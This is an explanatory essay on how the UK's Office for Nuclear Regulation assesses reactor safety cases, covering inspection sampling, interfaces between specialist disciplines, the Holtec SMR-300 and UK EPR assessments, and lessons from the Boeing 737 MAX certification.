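Inspectors also sample when they visit a plant to check whether its equipment and working practices match the paperwork. Dallas says three or four samples are enough for most inspection purposes. This figure refers to inspections, not to reading a safety case. Dallas does not derive it mathematically, but a simple calculation shows what samples of that size can and cannot do.

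Suppose that a fraction *p* of a large number of valves is defective, and that an inspector picks *n* of them at random and always recognises a defect. The chance that any one valve is sound is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one defective valve is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An inspector who checks four valves has a 76% chance of finding a defect if 30% of the valves are defective, but only a 19% chance if 5% are. In the second case, the inspector would need to check 59 valves to have a 95% chance of finding a defect. An inspector who checks a small sample can therefore find widespread weaknesses but will usually miss isolated ones.

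Four clean results are weaker evidence than they may seem. If half the valves were defective, an inspector would still have about a 6% chance of picking four sound ones.

A defect in a small sample is more informative. Suppose an inspector had thought it equally likely that 5% or 30% of the valves were defective. After finding at least one bad valve among four, the inspector should consider 30% about four times as likely as 5%. Dallas says that a weakness is "most unlikely to be an isolated case". The calculation supports a somewhat weaker claim. Dallas tells inspectors to follow up with more samples, which they need to check only for the weakness already found.

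In practice, inspectors look where they expect trouble rather than choosing at random, which improves their chances of finding a defect if they are right. If 5% of all the valves were defective but 30% of those in a damp basement were, four checks in the basement would be more likely to find a defective valve than four random checks. The inspector should normally choose the samples. If the company has to choose them, the inspector must make sure it cannot select the best ones.

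Dallas says that inspectors who are short of time should take fewer samples rather than examine each one in less depth. The formula helps to explain why, because it assumes that every check would reveal a defect if there were one, and a superficial check may not. An inspector could glance at 100 valve certificates without learning that the laboratory's equipment was faulty, whereas one thorough check would be more likely to reveal it.

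### Questions and verbal assurances

In almost every assessment, the inspector has questions that the submission does not answer. ONR sends them to the company as regulatory queries, and the replies can become an important part of the evidence. For example, Holtec's safety case did not include a formal submission on the pressuriser, so the inspector relied on a supporting document and Holtec's response to a query.

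Companies sometimes answer in a meeting instead, and expect the inspector to take their word for it. Dallas is wary of this. If the point is important to the judgement, the inspector should ask for documents. Without them, the inspector may still accept an assurance if at least one of several conditions holds:

- The safety case would stand without it.
- There is little or no room for misunderstanding.
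- It states a fact and does not depend on the speaker's opinion.
- The speaker is competent, well informed and authorised to give it, and is not repeating what someone else said.
- ONR has already established the point in earlier work.

Each of these is a weak test alone, since a competent engineer can be honestly mistaken about a plain fact. The stricter rule is that any matter central to the case always requires further evidence, even if the company has to repeat the work behind its original assertion. When inspectors accept an assurance, they must record who gave it, which makes the statement traceable and reminds the speaker that they are answering formally for the company.

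A written answer can also state an intention without giving evidence. The inspector noticed that Holtec had placed a weld close to a change in the reactor vessel's wall thickness, where stresses tend to concentrate and flaws are more likely. Holtec replied that analysis could show the current concept to be acceptable, but that it expected to design out some of the known issues. The inspector accepted this as reasonable for an early design and left the detail for later regulatory work. ONR will still have to check whether Holtec makes those changes.

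A company that accepts an inspector's concern may ask how to address it. Inspectors should explain what the law requires and encourage a workable solution, but let the company choose it.

### From findings to a conclusion

The inspector decides whether a submission is adequate by comparing the findings with relevant good practice. Dallas wants a specific statement of how far the company has met it. Saying generally that a case meets the "intent" of ONR's principles is not enough, because nobody could later tell which principles the inspector had considered or where the company had fallen short.

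The SMR-300 report ties most of its judgements to numbered principles. Holtec intends to make the vessel from thick forgings, so it will have no welds along its length or around the core, where neutron damage is greatest. The inspector found this consistent with two principles, one on the form of the metal and one on the position of welds. The inspector also agreed that attaching the pressuriser directly to the steam generator would bring a considerable safety advantage, because it removes a connecting pipe that has fatigued in other reactors.

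If a company supports a claim with several arguments, ONR tells inspectors to judge each one separately before considering the case as a whole. They must also look for anything that could undermine more than one. For its most reliable components, Holtec argues both that it will design and make them well and that they will tolerate any remaining defects. A mistake about how radiation affects the vessel's steel could weaken both arguments, so together they would give less protection than two independent arguments.

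Holtec made a different kind of error with the containment. A component's safety class should reflect what would happen if it failed. Holtec provisionally put the containment in Class 1, but left out the consequences of a complete collapse because the structure would follow a well-established design code. The inspector objected that a company cannot use the design code to dismiss a credible failure at this stage, because the classification is needed to judge whether the code is strict enough. A collapse could flood the reactor area. Holtec had also put the protective coating in Class 2, although the Class 1 containment depended on it to prevent corrosion. The inspector raised an observation covering the containment's classification and its use as a water tank.

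The inspector raised three observations, on the ageing strategy, the vessel's steel and the containment, but none was serious enough to rule out construction. In other areas, Holtec's information on the design assessment met the inspector's expectations for Step 2. Holtec produced a plan to resolve each observation, and the inspector judged the plans appropriate, provided Holtec carried them out properly.

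That condition matters because ONR had agreed to plans and had not seen the results. Holtec still had to develop a method for lining the coolant pipes, show that the pressuriser could withstand repeated heating and cooling, and explain how the steam generator would avoid the vibration seen in America. It had also proposed a reliability class between Class 1 and the highest, without showing why it needed one or identifying any component that belonged there. The inspector left the proposal for ONR to examine if Holtec ever used the class.

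### Review and ratings

An inspector facing a difficult or contentious judgement can consult colleagues in the same discipline or one of ONR's working groups. ONR also has procedures for peer reviewing reports (NS-TAST-PROC-001) and for resolving differences of professional opinion. According to ONR's *regulatory guidance*, not all of its internal instructions are public, and the peer review procedure is not on its public list of assessment guides. The title page of the SMR-300 report identifies the author only as "Inspector" and names no reviewer. Outsiders can read the inspector's reasoning but cannot easily tell who challenged it or how rigorously.

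A court or public inquiry may also examine the judgement, perhaps years later, after an accident. The inspector would then have to show that a reasonable, suitably qualified person would have carried out the same assessment, which is Dallas's test of whether an inspector has done enough. An inspector can meet this test even if the judgement proves wrong, but needs good records, because even a sound judgement may be impossible to defend if nobody wrote down the evidence.

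In a formal permissioning assessment, the inspector also gives the company's submission a colour.

| Rating | Typical findings | Usual effect on permission |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The case generally meets relevant good practice, with minor shortfalls at most | The inspector recommends permission |
| Amber | There are significant shortfalls, or many technical issues that ONR must follow up | ONR considers withholding permission |
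| Red | There is a major non-compliance or inadequacy that needs prompt intervention | ONR withholds permission, and may order a shutdown if the case was meant to justify continued operation |

The inspector picks the colour that fits best overall, and ONR expects most companies to receive mainly green ratings. The inspector's conclusions on the SMR-300 do not include a colour rating. A Step 2 assessment does not give Holtec permission to build anything.

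The rating applies to the submission as the company formally delivered it, before ONR's interventions improved it. If a company submitted a poor case, made major changes under pressure from an inspector and then received permission, the rating would still reflect the original case. ONR would also ask why the company's own reviewers had approved it.

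## Gaps and shared assumptions between specialisms

A structural integrity inspector can judge a weld, but another specialist has to work out how severely an accident would strain it. A point where one specialist's conclusion depends on another's is called an interface. A reactor has many interfaces, and a safety case can fail at one even when every specialist has done good work.

### Three kinds of interface

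At some interfaces, one specialist hands a value to another. For example, structural integrity specialists need the temperatures and pressures from fault studies to judge the loads on the reactor vessel. They can only use these figures safely if they know the assumptions behind them. An analyst who wants to be pessimistic about whether the core will stay cool assumes that the emergency water arrives late and in small amounts. The pessimistic assumption for the vessel is the opposite, because a large, early rush of cold water puts more stress on hot steel. A structural specialist who received the analyst's figures labelled "conservative" could easily assume they described the worst case for the vessel, even though they were close to the best case.

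At other interfaces, two specialists judge the same item and can disagree. For example, control and instrumentation specialists and cyber security specialists both judge the software that shuts down a reactor. If the supplier released a security fix, the cyber security specialist might want it installed within days, while the control and instrumentation specialist might want months of testing first, because any change to the software could introduce an error.

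Specialists can also rely on the same assumption. A typical one is that the operators will respond in time. A fault studies specialist relies on it when accepting a simulation, a probabilistic analyst assigns it a probability, and a mechanical engineer may accept a hand-operated valve because of it. Only the human factors specialist is competent to test it. This kind of interface is the easiest to overlook, because each specialist can take the assumption from the company's documents without exchanging anything with the others.

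### Three ways an interface can fail

In the earlier example of a reactor that loses its grid connection, an operator eventually has to open a valve to refill a water tank. The plant is dark, so the operator needs emergency lighting to find the valve. The electrical inspector regards the lighting as part of the operator's working conditions and leaves it to the human factors inspector. The human factors inspector regards it as electrical equipment, so neither inspector checks it and the assessment has a gap.

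If both inspectors check the lighting, they may duplicate each other's work, and the company then has to answer two sets of questions about one calculation. More seriously, a reader may count two favourable reports as two pieces of evidence when both depend on the same calculation.

Two conclusions can also rest on incompatible assumptions. Suppose the fault studies inspector accepts a simulation in which the tank starts to refill 40 minutes after the fault, and the human factors inspector accepts trials in which every crew opened the valve within an hour. Both inspectors have read their evidence correctly and both reports are favourable, but the tank may run dry. Nobody could find the error by checking either report alone, so somebody has to compare the two times.

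### ONR's warning and its remedy

Dallas warns inspectors that if two specialists each assume the other will deal with a point near the boundary between their disciplines, they may leave a gap or do the work twice. The underlying difficulty is that plants, in the guide's words, "do not separate themselves conveniently" into the areas that specialists use.

ONR's remedy is for inspectors to identify the likely interfaces before starting an assessment and agree with their colleagues how to manage each one. They should also find out who speaks for the company in each area. They need to know where other regulators' legal powers begin, because gaps can arise between ONR and the Environment Agency as easily as between two ONR inspectors.

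An early agreement works well for boundaries that everyone can see in advance, such as the one between software reliability and cyber security. It is less useful for the emergency lighting, because inspectors can't agree who will check the lighting until one of them thinks of it. Design changes during an assessment can also create interfaces that did not exist when the inspectors made their plans. Dallas tells inspectors to update their plans as they learn more, but does not set a later point for checking the agreements with their colleagues. The passage on interfaces also does not mention incompatible assumptions, though two inspectors could divide the work perfectly and still assume different times for opening the valve.

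### What the published reports record

ONR's reports on individual topics each include a short section on "integration with other assessment topics". The inspectors use almost the same words to explain that its purpose is to prevent or mitigate "gaps, duplications or inconsistencies". Dallas leaves out inconsistencies.

ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Fault Studies* (2024), on the Rolls-Royce SMR, lists the main subjects the inspector discussed with other specialists. The inspector and the probabilistic analyst discussed how the company identified faults, estimated their frequency and grouped them for analysis. Subjects discussed with the fuel and core specialist included the limits the fuel must stay within and the design of the core. The inspector also worked with specialists in severe accidents, radiological consequences and internal hazards, partly to keep their assumptions consistent.

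The inspector also uses the scope description to state which effects of running the reactor without boron belong to fault studies, and to name the assessments that cover the other effects. A reader can then check whether those assessments did cover them, which is much harder when a report doesn't list what it leaves out.

ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Cyber Security* (2025), on the Holtec SMR-300, covers computer systems important to safety, which two specialists judged. The cyber security inspector regularly discussed these systems with the control and instrumentation inspector and attended that inspector's meetings with Holtec. Attending the meetings is a simple and probably effective precaution, because both inspectors hear the same answer from the company at the same time.

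Holtec's security work in general relies on its substitute for the British design basis threat, so the cyber, sabotage and physical security reports all assess it. Three inspectors examined this assumption, but a mistake in it could affect all three of their conclusions at once.

These records generally list the disciplines consulted and the subjects discussed, but not the values inspectors gave each other or any disagreement they had to resolve. For example, the fault studies inspector lists structural integrity among the disciplines consulted about whether equipment could do its job, but does not mention loads on the vessel. ONR's inspectors may have recorded more detail in the internal system where they keep their assessment plans.

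The lists do not always match, either. In ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Security* (2024), also on the Rolls-Royce SMR, the inspector names fault studies as a key interface, because the company used its safety analysis to work out which parts of the plant a saboteur might attack. The fault studies inspector's own list does not mention security. This may only mean that the security inspector needed the advice more. But if the safety analysis later changed, the fault studies inspector's list would contain no reminder to tell the security inspector.

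The security report also describes a direct conflict. A locked door delays both intruders and people escaping from a fire, so the inspector consulted the fire safety specialist to reconcile emergency arrangements with access control.

### When correct figures give the wrong answer

Holtec's main and backup protection systems could fail together because they shared equipment. People and machines can fail together for the same reason, and different specialists judge them. Suppose that a certain fault occurs 0.01 times a year, or once in a hundred years. Automatic protection should deal with it, but fails once in 10,000 demands. The operators can then step in, and they fail once in 10 attempts. If these failures are independent, the frequency of an accident is

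0.01 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷ per year,

or one in 10 million a year. The three figures come from different places. A fault studies or probabilistic specialist judges the first, a control and instrumentation specialist the second, and a human factors specialist the third.

Now suppose that the automatic protection fails because its instruments give false readings, and that the operators rely on the same instruments. They see a healthy reactor and do nothing. Their chance of failing is no longer one in 10 but one, so the result becomes

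0.01 × 10⁻⁴ × 1 = 10⁻⁶ per year.

The accident is ten times more likely, although no specialist's own figure was wrong. The operators do fail once in 10 attempts when their instruments work, but the calculation used that figure for a situation in which the instruments had already failed. It should have used the conditional probability that the operators fail given that the automatic protection has failed.

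In a real plant, the instruments would probably cause only some of the failures. If they cause a fraction *c* of them, and the operators always fail in those cases, the frequency is

10⁻⁶ × [*c* + 0.1 × (1 − *c*)] per year.

If the shared instruments cause a tenth of the failures, the accident is nearly twice as likely as first calculated. If they cause half, it is five and a half times as likely.

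Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. The human factors specialist may have watched crews deal with the fault many times in a simulator, but with working instruments. The control and instrumentation specialist has to tell them which instruments could fail together. Missing the connection can also lead the company to choose the wrong remedy. If shared instruments cause all the failures, training the operators until they fail only once in 20 attempts would halve the risk given by the first calculation but leave the real risk unchanged. A separate set of instruments would help much more.

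### The Boeing 737 MAX

Reviewers of Boeing's 737 MAX missed how a system, a sensor and a crew would interact. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, certified the aircraft in March 2017 as a new version of an older 737. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

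The FAA then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concentrates on a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down in certain conditions. It depended on a sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Preliminary evidence suggested that interaction between this sensing system and MCAS played a part in both crashes. The FAA (2021) later listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue in its own review.

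Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns. During flight tests, it extended the function to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. It did not add this change to the certification plans, and JATR found no documented safety analysis of the later versions of the software. Boeing described MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers about the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

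Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but according to JATR the information reached "disconnected groups" in fragments, so it was hard for anyone to recognise what the system could do. Engineers judged the design, while a separate group of pilots judged how airlines would operate the aircraft and train their crews. The engineers' side did not explain MCAS well enough for those pilots to understand its effects in service. In early 2016, a description of MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual, with no formal process to ensure that all the disciplines agreed. The board that decided on pilot training therefore could not judge whether pilots needed to learn about MCAS.

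JATR believes that if FAA staff had been fully informed, they would probably have demanded a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser, and that the analysis would probably have revealed the danger. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because the FAA already had a procedure for such cases.

When an aircraft is modified, reviewers look at what has changed and what the change affects. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensing system, and the new function, MCAS, did not affect it. The rules therefore did not require a review of the sensors, even though a false reading from one could activate MCAS.

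Boeing and the FAA also relied on a common assumption about pilots. FAA guidance for flight tests often allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing used these four seconds in its design. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would travel

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

before the pilot responded, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. JATR found no studies to support the timings. A test pilot knows which fault is coming, and an airline pilot on an ordinary flight does not. A false sensor reading could also set off other warnings at the same time, and Boeing's analysis of MCAS did not adequately consider how these might distract the crew.

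In another part of the certification, Boeing used different figures to check whether pilots could handle an aircraft with its stabiliser out of position. It assumed that the stabiliser moved for the three seconds prescribed in the regulation, at the ordinary electric control's rate of 0.2 degrees a second, which gives a displacement of only 0.6 degrees. The time was shorter because the regulation dealt with a different kind of event. But a failure could move the stabiliser at the faster MCAS rate, so pilots might still face a larger displacement than the check allowed for.

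Boeing's safety assessment also multiplied the probability of a system failure by 10⁻³, a figure from flight testing for the probability that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions, to reach the required 10⁻⁷. With that factor, the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the target. JATR thought the figure was meant to help choose flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

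The team's members made recommendations for each of these weaknesses, although they did not have to agree on all of them. They wanted the FAA to:

- hold mandatory reviews of the whole aircraft, including its crew, during certification;
- refuse descriptions of a function that are scattered among several documents;
- examine the parts that affect a change as well as those that the change affects;
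- bring the people who judge operations into the certification work;
- make applicants justify the response times they assume for pilots;
- obtain agreement from every discipline before anyone removes a system's description from the manuals.

Better coordination might not have been enough. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that certified parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS and later delegated it to that organisation. ONR does not let a company's employees make its regulatory judgements, so the comparison with nuclear assessment is imperfect. Even so, a regulator that delegates nothing can receive scattered information and pass it to people who never meet.

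### Naming a primary and a secondary reviewer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines many of the interfaces between specialisms before an application arrives. Since 1975, its staff have used a standing plan for reviewing safety reports. Each section covers one topic and names a primary reviewer. Some also name a secondary reviewer, who covers a part of the topic that needs different expertise. Under NRC definitions from 1987, the primary reviewer's branch keeps overall responsibility for the section.

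The introduction to NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2018), a draft revision, says that the NRC began to assign reviews by function instead of by office in 2007, so that a reorganisation would not make the plan out of date. NRC's *Instrumentation and Controls*, an older section, assigns its review to a particular branch. NRC's *Turbine Bypass System* assigns its review to whichever organisation is responsible for reviewing power conversion systems, and neither section names a secondary reviewer.

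A reviewer can depend on other specialists without needing one of them as a secondary reviewer, so the plan also lists "review interfaces". The NRC draft distinguishes six types, which include all three kinds of interface described above:

| Interface | What the NRC asks its reviewers to do |
|---|---|
| A value handed over | List the interface in both sections of the plan, because a change or an open question in one may affect the other |
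| An item judged twice | Keep the reviews consistent, and avoid sending the applicant duplicate or conflicting questions |
| An assumption held in common | Ask a reviewer from another organisation to verify the assumption where necessary |

The other types cover boundaries between closely related sections, descriptions scattered across the applicant's report, and subjects that affect much of the plant. The last group includes human factors and instrumentation, and the draft suggests a meeting of the disciplines concerned. NRC's *Primary, Secondary, and Review Interface SRP Update Review Responsibilities* (2017) lists the assignments in one large table, with columns for the reason behind each secondary reviewer and each interface.

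This system protects well against gaps within a listed topic. If nobody has checked the emergency lighting and a section covers it, the NRC knows whose job it was. Listing a value in both sections when one passes it to the other also avoids the mismatch in ONR's two Rolls-Royce reports, where only the security inspector recorded the connection with fault studies. Because the plan is permanent and public, a new reviewer does not have to rediscover interfaces that earlier reviewers found.

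The NRC's Standard Review Plan works less well for designs that do not fit its list of sections. The NRC wrote it for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and a new type of equipment may raise a question that belongs to no section. Staff can adjust the scope of a review for unusual features, but only if they notice that something is missing. Naming a primary reviewer makes clear who is responsible for a section, but it does not help that person spot a secondary reviewer's mistakes in work that may lie outside their own expertise.

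Shared assumptions are the hardest to catch this way. A reviewer will ask a colleague to verify an assumption only if it seems open to doubt, and the most widely shared assumptions often don't. When a colleague does verify one, the draft counts this as an interface only if the colleague contributes nothing to the written safety evaluation, so a later reader may not be able to tell who checked the assumption or how. A rule of this kind could have sent Boeing's four-second response time to a human factors specialist at the FAA, but the specialist would still have had to question the figure even though it matched the FAA's own guidance.

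## How the lead inspector turns specialist findings into one decision

The American plan for reviewing reactors assigns most reviews to specialists before an application arrives, whereas ONR leaves more of these assignments to the lead inspector who handles each request.

### Six stages from request to reply

ONR's permissioning procedure divides the work into six stages. ONR's diagram of the process names who acts but shows only four steps, so the table takes the roles for scoping and challenge from its guide to nuclear safety permissioning.

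| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm | ONR settles whether the company needs a regulatory decision before it can proceed | Lead inspector, specialists and delivery lead |
| 2. Scope | ONR works out how much evidence the decision requires | Lead inspector |
| 3. Gather evidence | Inspectors sample documents and visit the plant | Specialist inspectors and lead inspector |
| 4. Propose | ONR drafts a decision, taking account of other regulators and the company's own safety committee | Lead inspector |
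| 5. Challenge | Colleagues test the draft, more heavily if the risk is greater | Delivery lead and an independent inspector, with extra consultees in exceptional cases |
| 6. Communicate | ONR sends the company its decision | Lead inspector and delegated authority |

ONR usually advises companies to plan for three months, although the time depends on the size of the request and the quality of the submission.

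### Deciding whether to decide

Suppose the company in the earlier example wants to replace the two diesel generators that power its emergency pumps with a newer model whose start-up is controlled by software. The lead inspector first has to work out whether ONR needs to make a decision. Companies sort their proposed changes by safety significance and usually make the least significant ones under their own arrangements. ONR can also accept a submission "for information only", which leaves the company free to go ahead.

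ONR warns its inspectors that a company may put an activity in too low a category, or split a project into several small changes whose combined effect would deserve a higher one. The company might, for example, submit the new fuel tanks, the control cabinets and the generators as three separate minor modifications.

ONR may also want a hold point before construction, even though there is no radiation hazard yet, because the building's layout may rule out a safer arrangement later. Once the walls are up, moving one costs far more, and the company can set that cost against the safety benefit when it argues that the risk is ALARP.

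### Choosing the specialists

The lead inspector then decides which specialists ONR needs to hear from, based on factors such as the hazard, the novelty and complexity of the proposal, the safety margins, how much the company relies on people to act correctly, and the company's record. The lead needs an electrical engineer for the generators and a control and instrumentation specialist, possibly with a cyber security specialist, for their software. If the operators have to start a generator by hand when the software fails, the lead will also need human factors advice.

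The lead also has to look beyond nuclear safety. ONR's own security, safeguards, transport and site health inspectors may have something to contribute, and an environmental regulator may have powers over part of the project. Consulting them early helps expose conflicts, such as the one between access control and fire escape on the Rolls-Royce SMR.

The lead records all this in a permissioning plan. The plan names the advice that ONR needs, but under ONR's guidance it should not set out the specialists' detailed samples or the format of their advice. The lead can ask whether the new generators will start reliably, but must let the electrical inspector choose which test records to read. This stops someone without the expertise from steering the technical work. It also makes a poor choice at this stage hard to correct, because the chosen specialists may all do good work while nobody looks at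 the manual start.

Before the formal request arrives, the lead meets the company to learn what it intends. These meetings are most useful when the company is about to depart from relevant good practice or rule out an option, since ONR can object before anybody has spent much money. But ONR warns that inspectors who engage too early or too often can distract the company and compromise their independence. The company may also believe that ONR has accepted an immature draft. Inspectors who read a draft early should therefore give no formal feedback until the final version arrives.

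### Weighing the shortfalls

Dallas tells specialists to discuss any concern with the lead inspector as early as possible, rather than waiting for their reports, because the company may need a lot of time to fix it. In some cases ONR will insist on the improvement before it gives permission. In others it can give permission and record a regulatory issue, which obliges the company to produce an action plan that ONR then tracks.

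To choose between these courses, the lead has to consider the findings together. Suppose that the electrical inspector is satisfied with the generators. The control and instrumentation inspector finds that some tests of the starting software are incomplete but expects it to pass. The human factors inspector finds that the crews have not yet practised the manual start and recommends that they do so within six months. Each shortfall might be tolerable on its own, because the control and instrumentation inspector assumes that the crews can step in and the human factors inspector assumes that they will rarely have to. Together, these findings mean that the plant has no proven way of starting its emergency generators. The lead is best placed to notice this, and would have good reason to recommend that ONR withhold permission until the company has completed either the tests or the training.

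The colour ratings that specialists give to submissions would not be enough to make the decision, because the problem just described could exist with two greens and an amber, or even three greens. ONR's guidance on permissioning has no formula for combining the findings either, so the lead has to explain the reasoning in words.

That explanation goes into the project assessment report. ONR requires one for any decision it communicates through a licence instrument, and uses a shorter decision record for lesser hold points. The lead uses the report to justify the recommendation, and should mention how the company's highest safety committee discussed the proposal. The lead must also complete any necessary consultation with other regulators and refer to it where appropriate. Separate ONR guidance, NS-TAST-GD-108, covers how to produce both this report and the specialists' reports.

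### How colleagues challenge the recommendation

Besides the delivery lead's review of the project assessment report, ONR requires an independent inspector to check the licence instrument. The inspector confirms that the decision is technically and legally sound, and also checks clerical details, such as whether the document numbers in the instrument match those in the company's request. A wrong number could give a company permission to follow a version of the safety case that nobody has assessed.

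In exceptional circumstances, ONR adds a process called enhanced decision-making. A senior inspector or a division director can invoke it when a decision may attract media coverage or a serious challenge from the company, or when it would raise risk temporarily to lower it in the long run. Removing waste from a decaying store can involve this trade-off, because the work may disturb material that is fairly safe for now but will not stay that way.

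The decision-maker sends the unsigned report to other inspectors, typically including another senior inspector and an independent one. They usually have five working days to say in writing whether they support the decision. To avoid groupthink, ONR does not let them confer until all have replied.

A small calculation shows the value of this rule. Suppose that each of two consultees would notice a certain mistake half the time. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is

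1 − 0.5² = 0.75,

or 75%. If the second simply follows the first, the chance remains 50%. The real benefit is probably smaller than the calculation implies, because both consultees read the same project assessment report. If the lead has left out the untested manual start, neither is likely to ask about it.

ONR needs a favourable reply from every consultee to endorse the decision. If they cannot agree, the division director may call a panel. The panel can hear directly from the specialists, so it may learn something that the lead's report omitted, but ONR normally holds one only after somebody has objected.

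### When a specialist disagrees

If a specialist believes that the lead has given too little weight to a finding, ONR's *Resolving Differences of Regulatory Opinion* (2022) sets out how to resolve the disagreement. ONR aims for consensus, by which it means that nobody objects strongly enough to want to stop the decision, though inspectors may still disagree with parts of it.

Suppose the control and instrumentation inspector wants ONR to withhold permission for the generators, and the lead inspector wants to grant it. They should first talk to the delivery lead or to the professional lead, who heads the discipline. If that fails, either can write to ONR's regulatory oversight manager. The request must describe both positions, the evidence for each, who holds it and the consequences of rejecting it. ONR prefers the two sides to agree on the text, and doing so sometimes ends the dispute, perhaps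 because each side finds that it had misunderstood the other.

The oversight manager has five working days to confirm that the procedure applies and to appoint a resolution manager, normally from one level above the people who disagree. A disagreement between a specialist and their report's peer reviewer would go to the professional lead, while one about how the lead inspector has used a specialist's advice would go to the delivery lead. The resolution manager meets both sides, takes any independent advice needed and gives a written judgement with technical reasons.

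Anyone who still disagrees has three working days to appeal to a more senior manager. Appeals can continue up to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, whose decision is final within ONR. ONR defers the regulatory decision during appeals. A specialist therefore cannot veto the decision but can delay it and make increasingly senior people put their reasons in writing.

The procedure does not cover permissions that ONR has already granted, so specialists can use it only if they learn before then that the lead has discounted their advice. A lead could also soften a finding in the summary without meaning to. An internal accuracy check might catch this, but ONR requires one only where necessary.

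The choice of referee is also awkward, because a delivery lead who has to keep a programme on time may feel some pressure to find against the specialist whose objection is holding it up. ONR does say that the resolution manager should have had no detailed involvement in the dispute, and the oversight manager can appoint someone else if there is a conflict of interest. Inspectors cannot use the procedure anonymously, so those who fear the consequences of giving their names have to use ONR's whistleblowing process.

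Inspectors can also use the procedure to argue for less regulation. It covers disagreements about action ONR proposes to take as well as action it declines to take, so a lead inspector who thinks a specialist is asking too much of the company can seek a ruling.

### Holtec: joining 21 conclusions

The summary of the Holtec SMR-300 assessment shows how ONR combines findings when it is not deciding whether to grant a permission. During the 18-month Step 2, Holtec submitted more than 400 documents and ONR held more than 160 meetings with the company. Each of the 21 topics had its own assessment plan, and a delivery strategy set out roles and how to coordinate work across topics. The assessment group leads then had to combine 21 reports into one.

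ONR organised its summary by subject instead of summarising each specialist's report in turn. The summary covers the company's ability to design a reactor, the quality of its safety, security and safeguards cases, and then the plant itself, system by system. The part on operations, for example, draws on both human factors and radiological protection. A reader can see what ONR thinks of the reactor vessel or the control systems without knowing which specialist said what.

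The group leads also merged shortfalls. None of the 14 regulatory observations has human factors in its title, but the human factors inspector's concerns went into three of them, on probabilistic safety analysis, fault analysis and the management of design requirements. The observation on fault analysis also covers gaps in the list of possible faults, doubts about whether the plant could tolerate a heat exchanger failure, and the possibility that similar valves in several cooling systems would fail together.

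Merging findings lets Holtec address a common cause instead of answering several specialists separately. However, a reader would be unlikely to guess from the title "Fault analysis maturity" that the observation includes a question about valves. ONR will have to make sure that whoever closes the observation goes back to the individual reports.

If Holtec had found a gap itself and promised to close it, ONR sometimes accepted the promise without raising an observation. It raised an observation as well if the gap was complex, could become a regulatory shortfall or might force significant changes to the design. ONR also weighed how much a weakness mattered to a future permission. The structural integrity inspector had found the justification for the reactor's 80-year life insufficient, but no law requires a reactor to last that long. ONR could still license a plant with a shorter life, so the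 weakness was more of a threat to Holtec's ambition than to a future permission.

Some connections are easier to see when the findings are together. For example, ONR raised two separate observations about Holtec's design that both concern reliance on the depressurisation system. The first involves Holtec's second method of stopping the chain reaction, which would let the reactor settle at low power for more than 24 hours. A timer would then open the depressurisation system, and water containing boron would flow in and shut the reactor down. The second involves the core melting while the reactor is still under high pressure, which could throw molten fuel out of the vessel. The depressurisation system would normally prevent this, but its failure may be the reason the core melted, so ONR asked Holtec to consider a separate means of lowering the pressure.

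The group leads also had to consider a design choice that helps one discipline and hinders another. Holtec plans to put much of the plant underground, which makes the spent fuel pool and the control room harder to attack but complicates construction and dismantling. ONR found that Holtec had not fully shown that it had balanced these risks, but did not count this as a shortfall for such an early design, because other hazardous industries already manage underground pressure systems and tanks, and much depends on the ground at the eventual site.

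ONR concluded that it had found no fundamental shortfall, which is weaker than finding that the design is safe. For each part of the reactor, inspectors could conclude that it was adequate in principle, that it had a fundamental shortfall, or that they could not yet tell. ONR could recommend a favourable statement as long as inspectors found no fundamental shortfall, however many parts they could not yet judge.

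A good deal fell into the third category. ONR could not fully judge whether Holtec had identified all the important faults, whether the safety systems were diverse enough, or how the plant would behave in a severe accident. It also warned that "any or all" of the 14 observations could become fundamental shortfalls if Holtec failed to resolve them. The gaps in the fault analysis also limit the engineering conclusions, because a better analysis might show that a pump or valve matters more to safety than assumed and would therefore have to meet a stricter standard than the one ONR applied.

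ONR put all this in the summary, so it did not mislead anyone who read past the headline. But a ministry or an investor may remember only that the regulator found no fundamental shortfall.

Holtec chose to stop its generic design assessment after Step 2, so it will not receive a design acceptance confirmation, the formal approval at the end of a full assessment. In September 2025 it announced plans with EDF, the French energy company, and the developer Tritax to build SMR-300s at Cottam in Nottinghamshire. ONR advises Holtec to think carefully about when to do the remaining work, because waiting until a future operator applies for permission to build could cause extra cost and delay.

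### The UK EPR: one specialism changes a design

In the assessment of the UK EPR, a reactor designed by the French companies EDF and Areva, concerns from a single specialism were enough to force a change. The reactor relied heavily on computers for both normal control and protection, and British control and instrumentation inspectors were not satisfied that the systems were sufficiently independent. They raised a formal regulatory issue in 2009, and that November the British, French and Finnish regulators published their concerns in a joint statement.

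A regulatory issue is more serious than the observations ONR raised about Holtec. ONR explains in its Holtec summary that a regulatory issue would be a fundamental shortfall in the design. EDF and Areva eventually agreed to add a backup safety system that did not use computers.

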